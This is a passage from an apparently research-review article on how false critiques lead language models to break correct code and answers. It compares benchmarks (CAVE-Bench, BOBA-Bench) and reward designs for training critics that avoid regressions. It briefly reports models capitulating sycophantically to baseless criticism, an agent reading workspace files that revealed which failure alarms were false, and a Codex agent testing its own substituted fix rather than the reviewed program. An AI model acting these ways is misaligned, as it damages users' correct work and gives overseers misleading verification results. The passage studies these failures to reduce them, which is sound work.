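The rule is the most effective measure for stopping the agent from accepting blame, while the gates are slightly better at preventing damage once it has. Both effects are large for such simple measures. But every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that refused to change anything would get a perfect damage score. The score counts what the agent breaks but not what it fails to repair, the reverse of a fix-only score. A rule that requires evidence from the workspace could also lead the agent to reject a justified complaint whose evidence is elsewhere. Mao and colleagues note that the design could include justified accusations, which would show how much the remedies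 interfere with necessary repairs.

### Reviewers that reject correct programs

CAVE-Bench supplies the false critiques, so it doesn't measure how often a model would produce one. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) measured both f and b. Six current models from six companies reviewed short Python and Java programs, some correct and some buggy, against written requirements. They gave either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

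The experiment replicates one by Jin and Chen, who found that models rejected many more correct programs when asked for more than a verdict. The table shows how the rate of false rejections depends on the models and on who decides which programs are correct.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict alone | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
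| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six current models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six current models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

If the benchmark wrongly labels a defective program as correct, a reviewer who finds the defect is marked as having made a false critique. In MBPP, one of the original benchmarks, the test code defined a function containing the checks but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. MBPP also repeats programs. Eight programs that were labelled correct but failed stronger tests appeared 46 times in total, and a reviewer could lose a mark each time.

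For the audited labels, Farrag ran the programs on the strongest public tests and excluded those whose labels the results contradicted. Of the 424 remaining "correct" programs, 79 still failed on some valid input. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, although 6! = 720 isn't divisible by 7. The adjudicated labels account for these cases. They may make the reviewers look slightly better than they are, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that a reviewer had rejected. Under these labels, a program also counts as defective if it fails only at the limits of a number type. If those programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

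Label errors don't explain the whole fall from 60.7% to 5.9%. The figure fell to 20.3% with the original labels still in use, so that drop must come from newer models, different settings or both. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from better labels, although the audited figures also reflect added Java programs and a stricter way of reading the verdicts. Farrag expects that the same label errors inflated Jin and Chen's figures, but did not rescore their models' answers.

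Asking for a fix did little to improve detection, as the models missed about 1% of buggy programs whether or not they were asked for one. But when a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the subset with the strongest tests.

The edits to correct programs did worse. Of 406 edits to programs whose audited label was "correct", 50 failed the tests and 21 didn't run (17.5% in total). Excluding programs later shown to be defective, 35 of the remaining 121 edits did harm (28.9%). The rate rises because many edits to the defective programs were real improvements. The 28.9% rate is based on only 57 programs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

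These rates allow a rough estimate of the whole cost. Take 100 programs, ten of them buggy, and suppose that a developer applies every suggested edit without testing it. The models would repair about 9.2 of the buggy programs and break

90 × 0.059 × 0.289 ≈ 1.5

of the correct ones. That is a good trade, but it gets worse as the code gets better. With fewer than about two buggy programs in a hundred, the edits would break more than they repaired. (The plausible range for b puts this point between one and three in a hundred.) A developer who runs the tests first would avoid many of the breaks.

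### Invented flaws in self-review

*Self-Refine*, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, did well in its original evaluation but has done worse at producing working code. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, tested it on programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and found that it often lowered the share of problems solved. Critics reported nonexistent flaws in working programs, and the reviser then introduced bugs into them. Using a smaller model as the critic, which was meant to save money, made this worse and also cost more, because the extra criticisms led to more rounds of revision.

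*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared Self-Refine with Self-Debug, which gives the model feedback from running the program. Both methods started from the same first drafts. Across 21 combinations of model and benchmark, one round of Self-Refine lowered correctness in 16 and raised it in four. Self-Debug raised it in 16 and left it unchanged in the other five. Self-Debug rarely broke correct drafts, whereas Self-Refine often broke more drafts than it fixed.

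### False alarms that mostly did no harm

The results on BOBA-Bench look much better. In one experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes received the usual failure message after submitting code that passed every hidden test. The chance of this false alarm ranged from 10% to 50%, and the agent then had one round to revise the code.

The code still passed after about 98% of these needless rounds. GPT-5.6 broke something in 1.4% of 2,143 rounds, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7% of 2,295. But the agents resubmitted the code unchanged only about 1% of the time, so nearly every false alarm led to unnecessary edits.

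The small risk from each false alarm adds up over a chain of twenty requests. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, GPT-5.6 went through about seven needless rounds of revision per chain, which took up about a third of the model calls. False alarms ended ten of its 100 chains. It completed 47, compared with 58 at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 60 when every alarm was true, and 44 when nobody checked its work.

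The agents broke passing tests more often when each repair began in a new conversation, with no memory of how they had written the code. In that setup, the five models with finished results broke a passing test in 3.5–11.4% of needless repair rounds. When half of its correct submissions were rejected, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67 of 100 chains, nine fewer than with accurate messages and about as many as with no messages.

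### Why the results disagree

| Test | Source of the false critique | What the reviser could check | Correct work broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAVE-Bench | An accuser, project file or the agent's own notes | Supporting records, but not the deciding fact | 12.5–60.1% of runs |
| Farrag | The model's own review | The code and requirement, without running anything | 28.9% of edits |
| BOBA-Bench, same conversation | A message that verification had failed | The specification, code and visible tests | 1.4–1.7% of rounds |
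| BOBA-Bench, new conversation | The same message | The same | 3.5–11.4% of rounds |

The choice of models can't explain the largest gap, because it appears within a single model. GPT-5.6-Sol damaged correct work in 48% of runs on CAVE-Bench, but in only 1.4% of needless rounds on BOBA-Bench, or 7% in new conversations. The harness probably isn't the reason either, since the four that Mao and colleagues tried made little difference to GPT-5.6-Sol. The gap also isn't simply due to BOBA-Bench being about code. Coding had the lowest damage rate of CAVE-Bench's six domains, but that rate was still 28% across all models.

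A more likely explanation is what the agent has to do to satisfy the critic. Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that "the repository does not satisfy the previous specification". The specification was right and the agent could read it, so an agent that took the message at face value would aim at behaviour the code already had. Accusations in CAVE-Bench often introduce a new standard, such as a partner's contract or an unseen policy, which the agent can meet only by undoing what was right. This is conjecture, because nobody has tried both kinds of message on the same work.

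A specific critique may also do more damage than a vague one. In Farrag's experiment, the model edited the program to change a particular behaviour it had already judged to be wrong. BOBA-Bench's message named no flaw, so an agent that found nothing wrong could make a harmless change and resubmit. Among true critiques, too, specific ones did more damage per revision, both in research reports and in BOBA-Bench's repair rounds. But Farrag's figure covers only programs that the models rejected, which may be unusually easy to misread or break, whereas BOBA-Bench picked correct submissions at random.

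Access to tests has better support. In the comparison of Self-Refine with Self-Debug, which holds the first draft fixed, damage was frequent without feedback from running the code and rare with it. Part of the reason may be that the model finds little to criticise in a program that passes its tests, so the feedback would lower f as well as b. BOBA-Bench added similar evidence by accident. In a first run of the false-alarm experiment, the agents' workspace contained files listing which alarms would be false, and GPT-5.6 sometimes read them, which gave it proof that its work was right. It resubmitted unchanged code after 11% of false alarms in that run, and after 1.4% once the researchers had hidden the files.

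Being able to run code isn't enough if the agent doesn't run the program under review. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs with permission to execute them. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix. All 171 ended in a rejection. By the audited labels, it rejected 18% of the correct programs, about twice the average for the six models without tools. When those six models were given the results of the requirement's own examples, false rejections fell by only 0.4 points on the adjudicated labels, which could be chance.

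Part of the gap may also come from how each benchmark tests for damage. CAVE-Bench replays events chosen to expose the particular harm that acting on the accusation would tend to cause. BOBA-Bench runs the developers' tests, which may miss some damage, and the agents changed the code in nearly every needless round. The true break rate on BOBA-Bench could therefore be higher than 2%, though it seems very unlikely that missed damage would bring it near 48%.

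An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from BOBA-Bench's passing code and changing one condition at a time. The agent would receive either the bare message or a description of an invented flaw, with the tests either available or hidden. The same tests would measure the damage in every condition.

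## Training critics to count what their critiques break

Researchers can train critics to do less damage, as long as the damage lowers the critic's reward. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic of computer programs with a method called CTRL, which works like this:

1. A language model drafts a program. This model stays the same throughout training.
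2. The critic reads the problem and the draft, without running anything, and writes eight different critiques.
3. The first model revises the same draft once under each critique.
4. Each critique earns a reward R of 1 if its revision passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise.
5. The training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of the push depends on how far a critique's reward lies from the average of its group, measured in standard deviations:

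A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a draft already works and two of the eight critiques lead the reviser to break it. The mean reward is 0.75, so the six harmless critiques each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two harmful ones each get −1.73. Training on this reward therefore discourages regressions, even though the reward doesn't compare the revision with the draft.

But a working program that the revision breaks gets the same zero reward as one that never worked. The reward also doesn't depend on how much the reviser rewrites. On a scale where 1 means identical code, revisions guided by CTRL had an average similarity of 0.31 to their drafts, compared with 0.48 for the untrained critic. Big rewrites may suit hard problems, where most drafts fail. On LiveCodeBench, more programs passed overall, but the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

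### Where repeated revision ends up

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with two probabilities. A right answer stays right with probability p_cc, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability p_cw. If a share a of the answers is right now, the share after another round is

a′ = a × p_cc + (1 − a) × p_cw

In the long run the share stops changing. Setting a′ equal to a gives the level where it settles:

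a* = p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw)

| Critic | p_cc | p_cw | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% |
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.45 = 33% |

Subtracting the long-run level from both sides shows what happens on the way there:

a′ − a* = (p_cc − p_cw) × (a − a*)

With the strong critic, each round leaves 60% of the gap between current accuracy and 75%. Accuracy that starts at 10% rises to 36%, then 52%, then 61%. Accuracy that starts at 90% falls to 84%, then 80%, then 78%. So even the strong critic lowers accuracy that starts above 75%, because so many answers are already right that it breaks more than it fixes.

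The formula applies when the reviser always keeps the newest version. In their simulation, Xie and colleagues add a step that picks one answer from all the versions so far. This can recover an answer that a later round ruined, so accuracy can exceed the long-run level.

They also measured both kinds of change on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. The reviser, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.88% of the problems with its first drafts. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all problems.

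| Critic | Repairs | Regressions | Right after one revision | Share of right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 | 23% |
| Supervised training only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 | 38% |
| CTRL | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 | 11% |

The paper defines its regression figure as a share of the drafts that were right, but the totals add up only if it is a share of all problems (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). The last column converts the figure to a share of the correct drafts. The critic that broke 0.85% of all programs broke about one in nine of those that worked.

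The supervised critic learned to imitate critiques written by a model with access to the test results. This made it better than the untrained critic at judging whether programs were correct, but its critiques broke more programs. When the critic was trained with the reward, most of that damage went away.

On MBPP+, an easier benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder started at 77.8% accuracy. With GPT-4o as the critic, one round of revision repaired 3.8% of all programs and broke 4.2%. If later rounds repaired wrong programs and broke correct ones at the same rates, accuracy would eventually fall to about 76%. It fell further, to 74.6% after five rounds. With CTRL, accuracy was 78.8% after one round and 78.7% after five.

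The model predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Given CTRL's first-round rates on CodeContests, it predicts 22% accuracy after five rounds, but actual accuracy was 16.2%. Presumably the reviser fixes the easy mistakes first, so p_cw falls with each round.

### Aggressive and conservative critics

A reward can also make a critic more destructive. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three rewards on school-level maths problems. The first gave 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in CTRL. The second was the revision's score minus the draft's. The third, meant to encourage corrections, gave 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right and 0 for a wrong final answer.

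The third reward produced an aggressive critic that repaired more wrong answers but kept steering the reviser away from right ones. This happened because the reward for repairing a wrong answer is 1.0 higher than for leaving it wrong, while the reward for keeping a right answer is only 0.2 higher than for ruining it. A critic that can't distinguish right drafts from wrong ones can therefore ruin four right answers for every wrong one it repairs and still increase its total reward.

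The first two rewards produced conservative critics, which broke fewer right answers but fixed barely more wrong ones. It makes sense that the two behaved alike, because subtracting the draft's score lowers the reward of every critique of that draft by the same amount and so doesn't change how the critiques rank.

Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right or wrong drafts, and worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for a correct verdict on the draft. In the second, it earns a reward for a right final answer and a smaller one for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

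During training, this raised the rate of repairs and lowered the rate of regressions. Xi and colleagues show the two rates only as curves, and their test results are net figures. For a small model on the MATH benchmark:

| Critic | Right final answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised training only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |

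On AQuA, another maths benchmark, the supervised critic lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, so its critiques must have turned at least 3.5% of all answers from right to wrong. Critique-RL raised accuracy to 56.7%.

Much of the restraint seems to come from the verdict reward. When Xi and colleagues put the aggressive reward into the second stage but kept the verdict terms, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on MATH and 2.0 on AQuA, compared with 1.3 and 3.2 points when they dropped the verdict terms. But better verdicts don't always lead to better revisions. With a stronger reviser on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, Critique-RL judged 51% of drafts correctly and the supervised critic 24%, yet the final accuracies were 30.4% and 29.8%.

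### A separate weight for each outcome

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, base the reward directly on the four cells of the before-and-after table. They call a regression "sycophancy", since the model gives up a right answer under pressure. The weights are:

- 1.0 for a repair
- −1.0 for a regression
- 0.6 for a right answer that stays right
- −0.1 for a wrong answer that stays wrong

ReCrit trains the model that answers and revises. The criticism comes from fixed templates that oppose the answer, support it or neutrally ask for a check, such as "Can you verify your reasoning?" None of them points out a flaw, so the model has to work out whether anything is wrong. The same reward could also train a critic. An invented example shows how this reward would differ from the earlier ones. Three critics each handle 100 answers, of which 50 are right.

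| | Careful critic | Aggressive critic | Critic that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Regressions | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Kept right | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| Left wrong | 35 | 20 | 50 |
| Total reward for right final answers | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Total with Critique-RL's aggressive reward | 24 | 36 | 10 |
| Total with ReCrit's weights | 33.5 | 26 | 25 |

The careful and aggressive critics end with the same accuracy, so a reward for right final answers scores them equally. ReCrit's weights give the careful one a higher score. Ruining a right answer lowers the score by 1.6 compared with keeping it, and repairing a wrong one raises it by 1.1 compared with leaving it, so offsetting one regression takes about one and a half repairs. The aggressive critic barely exceeds that ratio, so it scores only slightly higher than doing nothing.

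Xu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. They added the method's parts one at a time to Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the three subjects.

| Version | Repairs | Regressions | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for right final answers | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
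| Reward for the four outcomes | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
| With calibrated weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| With more weight on the revision | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| With a final-answer module | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

Rewarding correct final answers increased repairs and regressions about equally, so the net gain was near zero. By the fifth row, repairs had almost tripled and regressions had fallen by more than a third. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since one answer moves the score on the 200-question chemistry test by half a point.

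The complete system, in the last row, includes the final-answer module, a second model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks an option. Xu and colleagues present it mainly as a way to make the format of answers consistent. Tidying unreadable answers might explain some of the extra repairs but hardly explains the extra regressions, so the module probably often changes the answer itself. As a result, the complete system turns more right answers into wrong ones than the untrained model does. With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, regressions rose from 1.4% to 5.5% of questions, while repairs rose from 0.3% to 19.1%. That is an excellent result overall, but the version in the fifth row would be better for anyone who mainly wants to protect right answers.

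The small penalty for answers that stay wrong also needs careful tuning. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.5% to 5.1%. At 0.4, repairs fell sharply and regressions rose, apparently because the model had learned to change its answers whenever someone questioned them.

Even a strong model can lose right answers this way. Xu and colleagues write that criticism made Qwen3-max lose 6.98% of its right answers in biology, but as with CTRL, the figure is a share of all questions. Only 51% of the first answers were right, so the model lost nearly 14% of its right answers.

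### Penalising false critiques or discarding bad ones

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) penalises the critic for a false critique but not for any regression that follows. The critic gets one point for a correct verdict on a maths solution. If the solution was wrong and the critic said so, it also gets the share of eight revisions that come out right. A critic that calls a right solution wrong loses the verdict point, and it loses the same amount whether or not the revisions break the solution.

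This indirect protection may be enough in practice. The reviser acts only when the critic calls a solution wrong, so every regression starts with a false verdict. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 14.4% to 21.2% after one round. With the same amount of training on verdicts alone, it reached 19.6%. These are again net figures.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The method, on-policy critique distillation, keeps a critique only if the revised answer is right and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. It then trains the strong model to produce, without a critique, what it would have produced with one. It does not reward or penalise the critic for its critiques.

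A critique that makes a correct answer wrong fails the first check, so the system discards it but doesn't penalise the regression, and the weak critic can make the same mistake in the next round. The filter also accepts critiques of answers that were already correct, if the answer stays correct and the critique seems useful.

To test how much harm such critiques do, Jin and colleagues took critiques that had turned a right answer wrong and gave them to the strong model with its other answers to the same question. At least one of 16 attempts was right on 83.3% of the science questions, compared with 90.4% when each answer got its own critique and 83.8% with no critique. This measure hides most regressions, since a question counts as solved even if the critique makes 15 of the 16 answers wrong.

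### Damage to work that was already wrong

The rewards in CTRL, ReCrit, *RefCritic* and the main experiments of *Critique-RL* mark a whole answer right or wrong, as does the correctness check in Jin and colleagues' filter. They therefore miss any damage to an answer that was already wrong. If a revision reduces the number of tests a program passes from 90 out of 100 to 40, CTRL's reward is 0, the same as if the revision had raised the number to 99. With ReCrit's weights, both revisions would get −0.1.

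On CodeContests, 92% of the first drafts failed, so CTRL's regression rate covers only the other 8%. A long research report almost always has some flaw, so a pass/fail standard would count it as wrong both before and after revision, and training would not penalise the critic for paragraphs that its critique made the reviser drop.

Scoring the whole text instead of giving a verdict on it helps only partly. Xi and colleagues also trained a critic of news summaries, using another model's overall rating as the reward. The average rating rose from 19.7 to 20.8 with this critic and to 19.9 with an untrained one. But an overall rating combines gains and losses, so a revision that makes a summary clearer but drops a fact could still raise it.

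Kim and colleagues train critics of creative writing and research reports with a reward focused on the aspect being criticised. A judge model reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision, then gives one score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect improved. This is meant to avoid rewarding the critic for improvements that a second attempt would bring anyway. The judge also checks that the revision still fits the original instruction, which may catch cases where the revision drops something the user explicitly asked for. But the score doesn't include a separate check that the revision kept the draft's other strengths.

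### Rewards that check each test before and after

Programs with many tests allow a finer reward. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents FixAudit, which compares the draft and the revision test by test. In the paper's example, a program must find how far street lamps have to shine to light a whole street. It handles the right-hand end and the gaps between lamps but omits the left-hand end. A good revision adds the missing check and leaves the rest unchanged.

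FixAudit trains one model in two roles, a "Fixer" that revises programs and an "Auditor" that writes tests to expose their remaining bugs. In the first round, the Fixer gets a test that the draft fails. Its reward is 1 if the revision passes that test and still passes every test the draft passed, and 0 otherwise. Many of these tests are hidden from the model, so it can't write code just to pass them.

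In the second round, the Auditor supplies the failing test. The Fixer again earns 0 if it breaks any test that passed before. If it breaks none, it earns

min(1, 0.1 × newly passed hidden tests) + 1 if every hidden test passes

The Auditor can be wrong about what a program should output, which makes its test a false critique. The Fixer doesn't have to pass such a test, and it gets the bonus for keeping an already correct program correct. The Auditor gets no reward for a test with the wrong expected output. But it isn't penalized when a valid test leads to regressions, so only the Fixer is trained to avoid breaking things.

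Under this rule, a second-round revision that passes ten new tests and breaks one earns 0, less than the 0.1 for a revision that passes one new test and breaks none. But a faulty program that the Fixer leaves unchanged also earns 0, so the rule adds no penalty for breaking it further.

With this training, a seven-billion-parameter model solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with about 25% for a model more than four times its size without the training. This result reflects the whole system, including separate training in predicting what programs output, so it doesn't show how much the rule against regressions contributed.

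Other recent rewards for coding agents include the project's old tests but combine all the test results into one score. *ExecCritic* gives the reviser 0.2 if its patch passes the one test used as feedback but fails the full suite, and at least 1.0 if it passes both. An incomplete fix and a regression can therefore earn the same 0.2. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that is full only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and partial if some do. If the partial reward depends only on how many tests pass, a repair can offset a regression.

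A similar reward for research reports could replace tests with a list of requirements, as MR DRE does when it grades each version. FixAudit's strict rule would work badly there because, as with the strict rule for factual corrections, an inconsistent judge would often find a loss in a harmless revision. If the reward instead deducted a fixed amount for each lost requirement, one mistaken verdict would lower it only by that amount.
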